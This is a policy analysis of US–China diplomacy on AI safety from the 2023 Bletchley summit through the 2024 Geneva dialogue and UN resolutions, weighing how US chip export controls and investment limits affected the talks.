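Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had invited China to a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The invitation caused a dispute in his party. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to reconsider, saying that Beijing saw AI as a "means of state control and a tool for national security", according to Eto.

Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) acknowledged that inviting China might appear contradictory. Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Washington had just tightened its chip controls, and others expected Britain to align more closely with the United States. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

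That argument is strong when the danger comes from the technology itself. If a developer anywhere could lose control of an advanced system or help someone build a biological weapon, an agreement without one of the two main AI powers would leave a large gap. The argument is weaker when the danger is the Chinese state's own use of AI, which was Truss's concern. The summit focused on dangers from the technology itself, which made it easier for Britain to invite China and for China to accept.

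### The delegation and the Declaration

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. He ranked well below the most senior Western guests, who included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, but he spoke at the opening session and came from the ministry closest to the technical questions. China had not previously joined a Western-led effort to manage the safe development of AI, according to NDTV. Chinese companies also took part, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

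A photograph in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* shows Raimondo listening to Wu beside Britain's technology secretary, two weeks after her department issued the chip rules. Wu told the summit that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides and help build an international mechanism for governing AI. He also said that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", in the translation Reuters quoted.

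Much of this came directly from the Initiative. Wu referred to it by name and repeated its call to share AI knowledge. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) put his demand for human control in its headline, while Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* highlighted his delegation's call for more representation of developing countries. His remark about equal rights was probably as close as he could come to the chip dispute without turning a safety speech into a trade complaint.

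China then joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration focuses on frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, along with some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. The signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might act in ways its developers had not intended.

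The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most powerful models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not legally binding, but they agreed to identify common risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies to reduce them. They also said the companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

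| Subject | China's 2023 Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | AI in general | Frontier AI |
| Control | AI always under human control | Unintended loss of control as a possible source of serious harm |
| Testing | Assessment according to risk level | Safety testing, above all by frontier developers |
| National differences | Full respect for different policies and practices | Approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws |
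| Developing countries | Equal rights, a greater voice and assistance | Help with AI capacity and development |
| International machinery | Talks at the UN on a new institution | A scientific research network, existing forums and further summits |
| Barriers to technology | Opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures | No equivalent |

China could easily accept most of this. The Declaration left each government free to regulate as it chose, and it included the developing countries that China claimed to speak for. A commentary in China Daily (2023) called the two documents similar in spirit, which is a fair description of what they say about inclusiveness and sharing the benefits of AI.

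The Declaration is much more specific about danger, though. China's 2022 ethics paper had asked governments to consider worst-case scenarios, and the Initiative acknowledged "unpredictable risks". Neither singled out the most capable general-purpose models as especially dangerous or connected them with biotechnology. By signing, China endorsed a more detailed account of catastrophic AI risk than it had published itself. It also accepted a text that omitted its usual objection to technological barriers, two weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls.

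### The second day and the scientists

China's part in the summit was mostly over after the first day. On 2 November, Sunak gathered a smaller group of governments and AI companies to discuss testing. The EU and ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, supported a voluntary plan for governments to help test new frontier models before and after release. Leading American and European developers also supported it. The group included neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company.

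Britain and the United States also announced their own AI safety institutes. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes a participant it calls "Yi", evidently Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that every country should have such an institute but that separate institutes were "not enough". He wanted them to form a network. ITPro took his appeal, made after governments had signed the Declaration, as a sign of how little it had achieved. At the time, China had no institute of its own to offer as a partner, and the governments that had one were working with their allies first.

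China kept a place in the summit's scientific work. The participants commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Zeng later represented China on its advisory panel. Reviewing published research requires much less trust than testing an unreleased model, because testing can reveal how the model works and what dangerous things it can do.

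Some Chinese scientists had already gone further than their government. In October, the International Dialogues on AI Safety held its first meeting at Ditchley Park in England. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the resulting statement with Bengio and other Western researchers.

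The scientists recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain level of capability and independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither the Declaration nor the Initiative contains such concrete measures. The scientists signed as individuals, however, and their support did not commit Beijing to anything.

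### Signing fifteen days after the rules

China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and signed the declaration, which is good evidence that it did not make participation in AI safety talks conditional on access to chips. It could have visibly protested the chip controls by cancelling, sending a junior diplomat or refusing to sign, and its commerce ministry had just promised "all necessary measures". This is better evidence than the 2022 ethics paper because China could have changed its mind about Bletchley until the day of the summit.

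A boycott would also have been a poor way to retaliate against the American chip controls, because Britain was the host and Sunak would have been more embarrassed than Biden. It would have pleased Truss and others who did not want China there, and left Western governments to write the first international statement on frontier AI by themselves. By signing, China gave up no technology, accepted no inspection and gained recognition as a power that others had to consult, so even a government that cared only about status might have attended and signed.

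China's exclusion from testing is harder to connect with the chip rules. The controls and the testing plan both reflected Western distrust of China, and governments that restrict a rival's access to AI chips are unlikely to invite it to examine their unreleased models. But the British objections to China concerned hacking and state control, and would have existed without the rules of 17 October. China's absence from the testing group also cannot count as a Chinese withdrawal, because the hosts chose their partners and China did not turn down a place.

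Bletchley also did little to change the relationship between the two main AI powers. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, considered China's involvement significant but saw open questions about its cooperation with the United States. Computing power was an obvious difficulty. The British government's account of the summit, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), named greater computing power as one cause of AI's rapid progress, and Washington was trying to deny it to China. The Declaration gave the two governments a common description of the risks, but no channel for discussing them directly. Biden and Xi agreed to create one when they met in California two weeks later.

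## From the Biden–Xi agreement to the Geneva dialogue, November 2023 to May 2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The summit's other two main agreements were to renew military contacts and to act jointly against the fentanyl trade. The two governments held the AI talks only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China protested there against American restrictions on its AI industry, which makes Geneva the clearest case of the chip dispute being raised in AI safety talks.

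### What the two presidents agreed

The two governments described the agreement in different terms. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold talks on AI but does not mention AI's risks or safety. It lists AI with climate change among the newer areas where the two countries share interests and should cooperate.

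Remarks after the meeting also show that Washington expected specialists to discuss dangerous systems, while Beijing seems to have had a broader conversation in mind. Biden told reporters that the two sides would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, listed the AI talks with climate change under global governance rather than under military and security matters.

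The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called the AI agreement modest and noted that its form and substance remained unclear. The presidents set up a standing working group on drugs but promised only talks on AI, so nothing obliged the two governments to meet more than once.

Xi also told Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and he called the stifling of China's technological progress a move to contain its development. Biden said the United States would keep taking "necessary actions" to stop others from using advanced US technology to undermine its security. Both governments listed export controls among the subjects for separate consultations, although the White House limited these to enforcement. Chinese officials therefore did not need the AI talks to argue about chips.

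Most of the October 2023 chip rules took effect two days after the summit, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The timing means little, because BIS had set the effective date a month earlier and the limits on Nvidia's main AI chips were already in force. Fortune (2023) reported that until late October, Nvidia had hoped to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the November deadline.

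The Council on Foreign Relations' *Meeting Low Expectations* suggested that Xi probably hoped the summit's results would prevent or delay new export controls. BIS did not issue another major round of chip controls until December 2024. But neither summit readout contains a promise to refrain from new controls, and the US government took several smaller steps against Chinese technology in the meantime.

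### US measures in the spring of 2024

The two countries acted fastest on the military agreement from Woodside. Their top generals spoke in December and lower-ranking officers met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The AI talks took six months to arrange, though the two governments co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in March.

On 4 April the Bureau of Industry and Security published corrections to the October rules, which it said fixed "inadvertent errors" and clarified the text. In the week before the Geneva meeting, the US Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some licences for sales to Huawei. Intel and Qualcomm had used such licences to supply processors for Huawei's laptops and phones. On 14 May, the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods. The tariff on electric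 cars would rise to 100 per cent, and the tariff on semiconductors would rise from 25 to 50 per cent by 2025.

These measures made the start of the dialogue awkward but did little to reduce China's supply of AI chips. The Huawei licences covered parts for consumer devices, and tariffs tax Chinese goods entering the United States without limiting what American companies can sell to China. In Geneva, China complained mostly about controls already in force.

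Earlier in May, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was considering a measure closer to the subject of the talks: limits on exports of the most advanced AI models. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) points out that these would have added to the existing chip controls and to proposed limits on Chinese access to cloud computing. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that whatever Americans called dangerous in Geneva might later be put under export controls.

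China did not cancel, just as it had not stayed away from Bletchley after a much more damaging round of controls.

### The delegations and their agendas

US officials set low expectations for the meeting. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that it would cover how the two countries defined "risk" and "safety", their domestic rules and their views on international governance. One official promised "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI" and said there would be no joint statement.

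Before the meeting, a senior US official told reporters that China was using AI, including in its military, in ways that undermined American and allied security. He said the United States had "taken targeted actions to address those risks" and would raise its concerns again in Geneva, Radio Free Asia reported. He did not name the actions, but the chip controls are the obvious example, so the United States, too, was connecting its restrictions with the risks of AI.

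Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). He ranked below Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley.

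Yang's delegation included officials from civilian ministries and regulators and from the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among its participants. The Chinese policy newsletter Geopolitechs noted at the time that the foreign ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance, did not lead the delegation.

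China's commerce ministry was also missing from the list, although the US Commerce Department sent officials. The US department houses both BIS and the US AI Safety Institute, and neither government specified which part attended. The Chinese delegation was better suited to protesting than to bargaining over the details of a licence rule. If Beijing had planned a serious negotiation over chips, it would probably have brought trade officials.

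### What each government reported

The two governments published separate summaries the next day. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese summary in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
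| Topics | Approaches to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development, which depends on safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Economic and social development |
| International rules | More work on a global consensus | A framework and standards with broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
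| Next steps | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in California |

Each government included its own complaint in its account of the meeting and left out the other's, and neither announced a second meeting. The only shared conclusion in the Chinese account was that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, while the official who briefed reporters beforehand had stressed military and security uses. China's complaint about restrictions "in the field of AI" was also broad, and could cover both the chip controls and Biden's August 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI.

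China's own summary of the talks suggests that it came to do more than complain, since the protest takes up one sentence, after passages on safe AI, the UN and cooperation with other countries. But a readout is a poor guide to how long anyone spoke, and outside accounts give the complaint more weight. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published a month later, reported that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of US limits on technology and proposed joint research and development projects.

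The proposal for joint projects was central to the disagreement. Beijing saw it as a natural test of whether Washington wanted cooperation or only Chinese restraint, while Washington saw a risk that joint development could give Chinese researchers some of the knowledge that the controls were meant to deny them. China-US Focus expected US officials to keep refusing such projects for the same reason they kept the controls. An exchange about testing methods would have been less risky, but there is no public sign that the two sides arranged one.

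Chinese state media presented the outcome as the result of American obstruction. A Global Times commentary was headlined *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024). Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that US officials' remarks before the meeting showed the hardliners would not change, but that China still hoped to cooperate.

### American and Chinese accounts of the meeting

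The harshest accounts of the Geneva dialogue appeared two years later, as the two governments considered new talks. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the US delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

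That account has since become common in Washington. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly write that the talks turned to politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched. They also say the meeting focused on military AI, which neither readout mentions.

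The delegations' leaders clearly had different specialities, but there is little evidence that their wider teams divided into American experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that generalists ran the talks on both sides and that Geneva badly lacked technical expertise. This is hard to verify because the two governments named only their leaders. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, but as policy officials, and their titles do not suggest that their jobs involved testing AI models. Yang's delegation included the science ministry and the regulator that oversees Chinese AI services.

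Two Americans close to the talks also disagree about why the Chinese delegates showed so little interest in extreme risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks their lack of interest was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found loss of control "a bit abstract" because they expected AI to spread through ordinary industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is really so uninterested in human-level AI or unaware of its dangers.

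If Sullivan is right, the conversation about extreme risks would have been short even without chip controls. If Remler is right, it is more likely that the Chinese delegates played down the risks as a bargaining tactic. Remler's view has some support, because China had acknowledged such risks when it signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. But the science ministry had led the delegation to Bletchley, so the two delegations may simply have held different views.

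The available Chinese accounts come from scholars and commentators, not delegates. These writers confirm the difference in priorities but judge it differently. Geopolitechs, whose author had joined several unofficial discussions in the preceding months, reported just after the Geneva dialogue that Americans mainly wanted to know whether China took "existential risks" seriously, while most Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far US controls would go.

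Some of these Chinese experts also thought China was ahead on regulation. Chinese companies already had to meet legal requirements on safety assessments, watermarking and training data, while the United States relied on voluntary commitments and an executive order that the next president might cancel. To them, an American lecture on safety was not very persuasive. Geopolitechs still judged the Geneva talks a modest success, calling them "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and considering a calm discussion an achievement in itself.

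Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that Beijing has consistently asked for technical discussions free of politics, which is almost the reverse of the American account (Xiao, 2026). She advises avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the next dialogue. This advice also applies well to the spring of 2024, though she does not mention that period.

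The American account probably gets the broad course of the meeting right, since it comes partly from people who were there and Chinese sources agree that the chip controls came up. It is less reliable on motive, because former officials have an interest in blaming the other side for a disappointing result, and the "high hopes" they remember do not match what officials told reporters at the time.

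### Why no second round met under Biden

Both governments remained open to further talks. China-US Focus reported that Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said on 6 June that Washington wanted to continue the dialogue. One possible subject was how each country was aligning its frontier models with human values.

Sullivan and Wang Yi then met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety but no second round. A month later, in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, the Chinese scholar Peng (2024) still treated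 the second round as agreed and called the Geneva dialogue a good beginning.

It never took place under Biden, and the official statements do not explain why. Several explanations are plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

- Urgency: Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang supported cooperation in principle but saw it as a longer process than Washington did. This is one participant's judgement, though China's vague phrase "at an appropriate time" is consistent with it.
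- Rank and organisation: the leaders in Geneva were mid-level officials with no standing body behind them. The Asia Society argues that this is the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president. The weakness is well documented, but its effect in 2024 is an inference.
- The US election: Americans voted ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, and China had reason to wait for the result. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) remarked that initiatives under an outgoing president "have little value". No Chinese official is known to have given this as the reason.
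- Chips: China's protest is on record, and so is Washington's refusal to relax the controls. There is no public evidence that China made a second meeting depend on relief.

The reason for the lack of talks after January 2025 is clearer. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm, and notes that chip controls became the main subject of US–China bargaining over AI. The two governments did not agree to hold AI talks again until May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

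### Whether chips blocked the dialogue or only occupied it

China cut off high-level military contacts with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only at Woodside. It did not break off the AI talks over chips. It sent a delegation despite the Huawei decision and the expected tariffs, and in August 2024 it agreed to meet again. At the August meeting, Wang also demanded an end to US "suppression" in science and technology, and Sullivan offered no concession.

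The August agreement is only weak evidence of good faith, since a promise without a date is easy to make. The dispute over chips may also have hurt the dialogue even if China never formally refused to meet. If China came mainly to seek relief from the controls, an American refusal would have left it with little reason to return quickly. Singer implies that Washington rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024, in which China would have promised stronger safety measures in return for easier access to chips. However, he does not describe an actual Chinese offer, and China's complaints about the controls do not amount to one.

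The chip dispute seems to have taken up time in the Geneva dialogue more than it blocked the talks. That difference mattered less because the two sides met for only one day and had no later session to make up the time lost to export controls. The dispute probably made a limited channel less useful, while the lack of a working group, the approaching US election and different views of AI's dangers made it easy to abandon.

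Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, is less critical of Geneva than the unnamed attendees are. He concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says both sides identified critical risks that needed further work. He also says it took more than a year to negotiate the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Peru that November. Chinese and American officials must therefore have been working on it before and after Geneva, while the chip controls were in force.

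## China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024

On 1 July 2024, seven weeks after the Geneva dialogue, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI that the United States co-sponsored. China had co-sponsored an American one in March. The two governments backed each other's resolutions while the October 2023 chip rules were in force and Washington was preparing to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Neither resolution is binding. The Chinese one is mostly about capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop, use and govern AI, so it is debatable whether it counts as work on AI safety.

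### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States led the UN's first resolution on AI, the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China was not among the 55 sponsors of the 11 March draft, but General Assembly records list it among the countries that joined them before members adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, had sought China's support since December, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China agreed only at the last minute.

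American diplomats took comments from 120 countries on the US resolution. At the request of developing countries, they added a passage on AI's threat to jobs and recognised that fair access to AI depends on electricity and broadband. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) presented capacity-building as one of the ways the resolution responded to those countries' priorities. Much of what China proposed in July was therefore already in the American resolution.

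The March resolution, which China co-sponsored, also lists many safety measures. It encourages governments to have AI systems tested before release, to let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, and to support labels for AI-generated content. It recommends monitoring risks throughout a system's life and sharing information about advanced systems. It also calls on states to stop using AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

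Each state was to apply the safety measures according to its own priorities, so supporting the US resolution committed China to little. The resolution is also milder than the Bletchley Declaration. The US representative spoke of existential challenges from AI when she introduced the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But the text lists discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious use, and does not mention loss of control.

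### What China's resolution asks of states

China submitted its own draft on 25 June with 27 other countries, nearly all of them developing countries. It had held four rounds of consultations with UN members, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). More than 140 countries were sponsors by the time the resolution was adopted. UN General Assembly records show that the late additions included the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia, which had not sponsored the American text. India and the Philippines had sponsored the American text but did not sponsor China's, though neither forced a vote.

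The UN General Assembly's Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), devotes most of its 15 numbered paragraphs to access. It encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans. It asks richer states, and developing countries that are able to, to provide training, technical help and joint research laboratories. It also asks them to transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government is required to do so. The UN Secretary-General was to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025.

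The resolution's introduction says that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Its definition of those words comes almost entirely from the March resolution, which described such systems as reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights, among other things. China's version leaves out "privacy preserving", and the rest of the text does not mention privacy.

Both resolutions exclude military AI. This made agreement easier because the United States justified its chip controls largely by the danger of Chinese military AI, and neither government had to address that argument at the UN.

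The Chinese text calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China could use this clause to object to export controls. The American resolution from March contains nearly the same words, though it recognises a need for more collaboration towards such an environment rather than directly calling for one. The United States could hardly reject language it had proposed three months earlier.

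| Subject | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China's resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe systems and a smaller gap in access to AI | A smaller gap in access to AI |
| Testing | Find, test for and reduce risks before release | Names testing only as a stage in a system's life |
| Incidents | Ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and misuse | No equivalent |
| Managing risk | Monitoring, safeguards and impact assessments | Minimise risks, and weigh them when expanding open-source AI |
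| Human rights | Respect them, and stop using systems that cannot comply | Respect them |
| Bias | Standards for training and testing to prevent discrimination | Active measures against racism and biased algorithms |
| Help for poorer countries | Funding, technical help and technology on agreed terms | The same, with joint laboratories, training centres and workshops |
| Business environment | Recognises a need for collaboration to provide a fair one | Calls on the international community to provide a fair one |
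| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Only two of the 15 numbered paragraphs in China's resolution mention risks. The first sets minimising them as one aim of cooperation, and the seventh asks governments to consider them when expanding the use of tools such as open-source AI. In the American resolution from March, about ten of the 17 measures in the main list concern testing, safeguards or oversight. Both resolutions cover access to AI, but China's omits most of the safety measures in the American one.

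The Chinese resolution acknowledges that badly designed or malicious AI could pose risks, but it proposes no robust frameworks against misuse and never mentions cyberattacks. Some readers have overstated what it says about safety. Correa (2024), who heads the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, writes in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* that the resolution calls for robust frameworks against misuse and cyberattacks.

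China also got less than it wanted on the UN's role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the resolution was meant to highlight the UN's central place in governing AI, but the text gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation. The narrower wording may have been a concession to the United States and other governments that preferred to discuss AI safety elsewhere.

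### Fu Cong's thanks and his complaint

*China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) gives the fullest account of Fu's remarks to reporters on the day the resolution was adopted without a vote. Fu said China was "very appreciative of the positive role" the United States had played, called the Chinese and US resolutions complementary, and looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation" with Washington on AI. China's resolution excluded military AI, but he said the world needed to reduce the dangers of military AI too, and that China broadly supported plans for a separate resolution on it.

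He then criticized a US Treasury proposal of 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He called the measures "sanctions", asked Washington to lift them, and said they did not fit the inclusive business environment that the resolution called for. He also argued that they would divide the world over AI standards and rules, so his objection concerned AI governance as well as trade.

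Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning commended the United States the next day for taking part in the consultations, according to Global Times' *UN adopts Chinese resolution on closing AI gap* (2024). In the same article, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, told Washington to stop its "unreasonable suppression".

China submitted its draft four days after the Treasury announcement and accepted American sponsorship a week later. It had strong reasons not to withdraw, because the resolution was its own project, most of the support came from developing countries, and American sponsorship made it look universal. The episode shows that Beijing could protest a new restriction and work with Washington in the same week, but it was a weak test of Beijing's willingness to do so because cooperating required little sacrifice.

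### What the investment limits would do

The Treasury proposal applied to money rather than goods, so it was not a chip control. It would carry out President Biden's August 2023 order on investment in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), American investors may bring Chinese companies management advice, contacts, prestige and easier access to other funding, as well as capital.

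Americans would have to report some investments to the Treasury and would be barred from others. The rules would cover buying shares, making loans that convert into shares, forming joint ventures and building new facilities, as well as some investments through foreign funds.

| What the Chinese company does | Investments banned | Investments to report |
|---|---|---|
| Designs chips | Chips above advanced thresholds set by BIS | Other chips |
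| Develops AI for sensitive uses | AI meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | AI meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, among other uses |
| Trains large AI models | Models above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Models above 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations |
| Trains AI mainly on biological sequences | Models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations | No separate threshold |

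The proposed limits for AI models were measured by the number of calculations used in training. The Treasury had not yet chosen among them and asked for comments. The highest proposed limit for a ban was a hundred times the lowest.

The proposal was closely tied to the chip controls. It used BIS's thresholds for advanced chips, and if the Chinese company was on the Entity List, it would ban deals that otherwise only had to be reported. Unlike chip exporters, investors would not apply for licences. They would have to work out for themselves whether a deal was legal, and the Treasury could penalise them if they failed to make reasonable enquiries. The Treasury could also exempt a deal if doing so was in the national interest.

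The Treasury cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation" among its reasons for including powerful models. Less than six weeks after the Geneva talks on AI risks, the US government was citing loss of control to justify cutting Chinese developers off from American capital. That gave Beijing a reason to be wary of American safety arguments, even if the Treasury's concern was sincere.

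Despite the protest, the Treasury issued a final rule on 28 October 2024 that largely followed the proposal, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*. The rule was to take effect on 2 January 2025.

### The action plan and the Group of Friends

China followed up in early September with a workshop in Shanghai, which it held with the UN Secretariat for nearly 40 countries. On 25 September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an AI capacity-building action plan at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted in New York. More than 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024).

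Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, set out five areas of work:

- Infrastructure: helping other countries build computing and digital networks.
- Industry: developing AI models and applications together, and supporting open-source communities.
- Training: holding ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.
- Data: developing resources in more languages and improving data security.
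- Safety: sharing policies and technical practices for testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI.

The fifth goes further than the July resolution, which did not ask states to exchange testing methods. But Wang named no partner, date or budget for it, though he did set a number and a deadline for the workshops. He also said that countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate".

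Wang also proposed a "group of friends", the UN's usual name for an informal set of states that promote a cause together. China and Zambia lead the group. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reports that it has held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. This count covers only the group's own events, so it does not show whether China met Wang's target of ten.

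This channel, which China had proposed and helped to run, had much more continuity than the Geneva dialogue. Fu's 2026 speech focuses on applications, open-source technology, computing power, data and talent. He supports the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, but does not mention testing, human control or any particular danger from AI.

### Development diplomacy or safety work

Bloomberg News described the July resolution as "largely symbolic" and important mainly as part of the contest between Washington and Beijing to write the rules for AI. There is a good case for that view, since the resolution contains almost no requests to the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems. China can win goodwill, and probably customers for its technology, by providing training and infrastructure, whether or not these make AI safer. Even Zhang Linghan, who praised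 the resolution, told Global Times that the American text emphasised security while the Chinese one emphasised development.

Chinese experts reply that unequal access is itself a governance problem. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University warned in the same article that competition between major powers could widen the gap between strong and weak countries. Zeng Yi, who had spoken at the Security Council and at Bletchley, develops the argument in the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). He calls safety and governance "vital components" of capacity-building and thinks countries need a realistic understanding of AI to make sensible decisions about it.

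This reply is partly convincing, because a government without trained specialists cannot check a model's safety or enforce rules on it, and will have little influence over rules that others write. The American resolution also lists wider digital divides among the harms that misused AI could cause, so the concern is not only China's. Developing countries had a further reason to care about access, because the October 2023 chip rules had extended licensing requirements to many of them.

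Fairer access to AI does not by itself make a system less likely to escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Wider access to open models could make misuse easier, and China's resolution acknowledges that such models carry potential risks. Capacity-building contributes to safety when it teaches officials to test and regulate AI. Wang's plan promised some such training, but the public record of the Group of Friends does not show how much of its training has covered those subjects.

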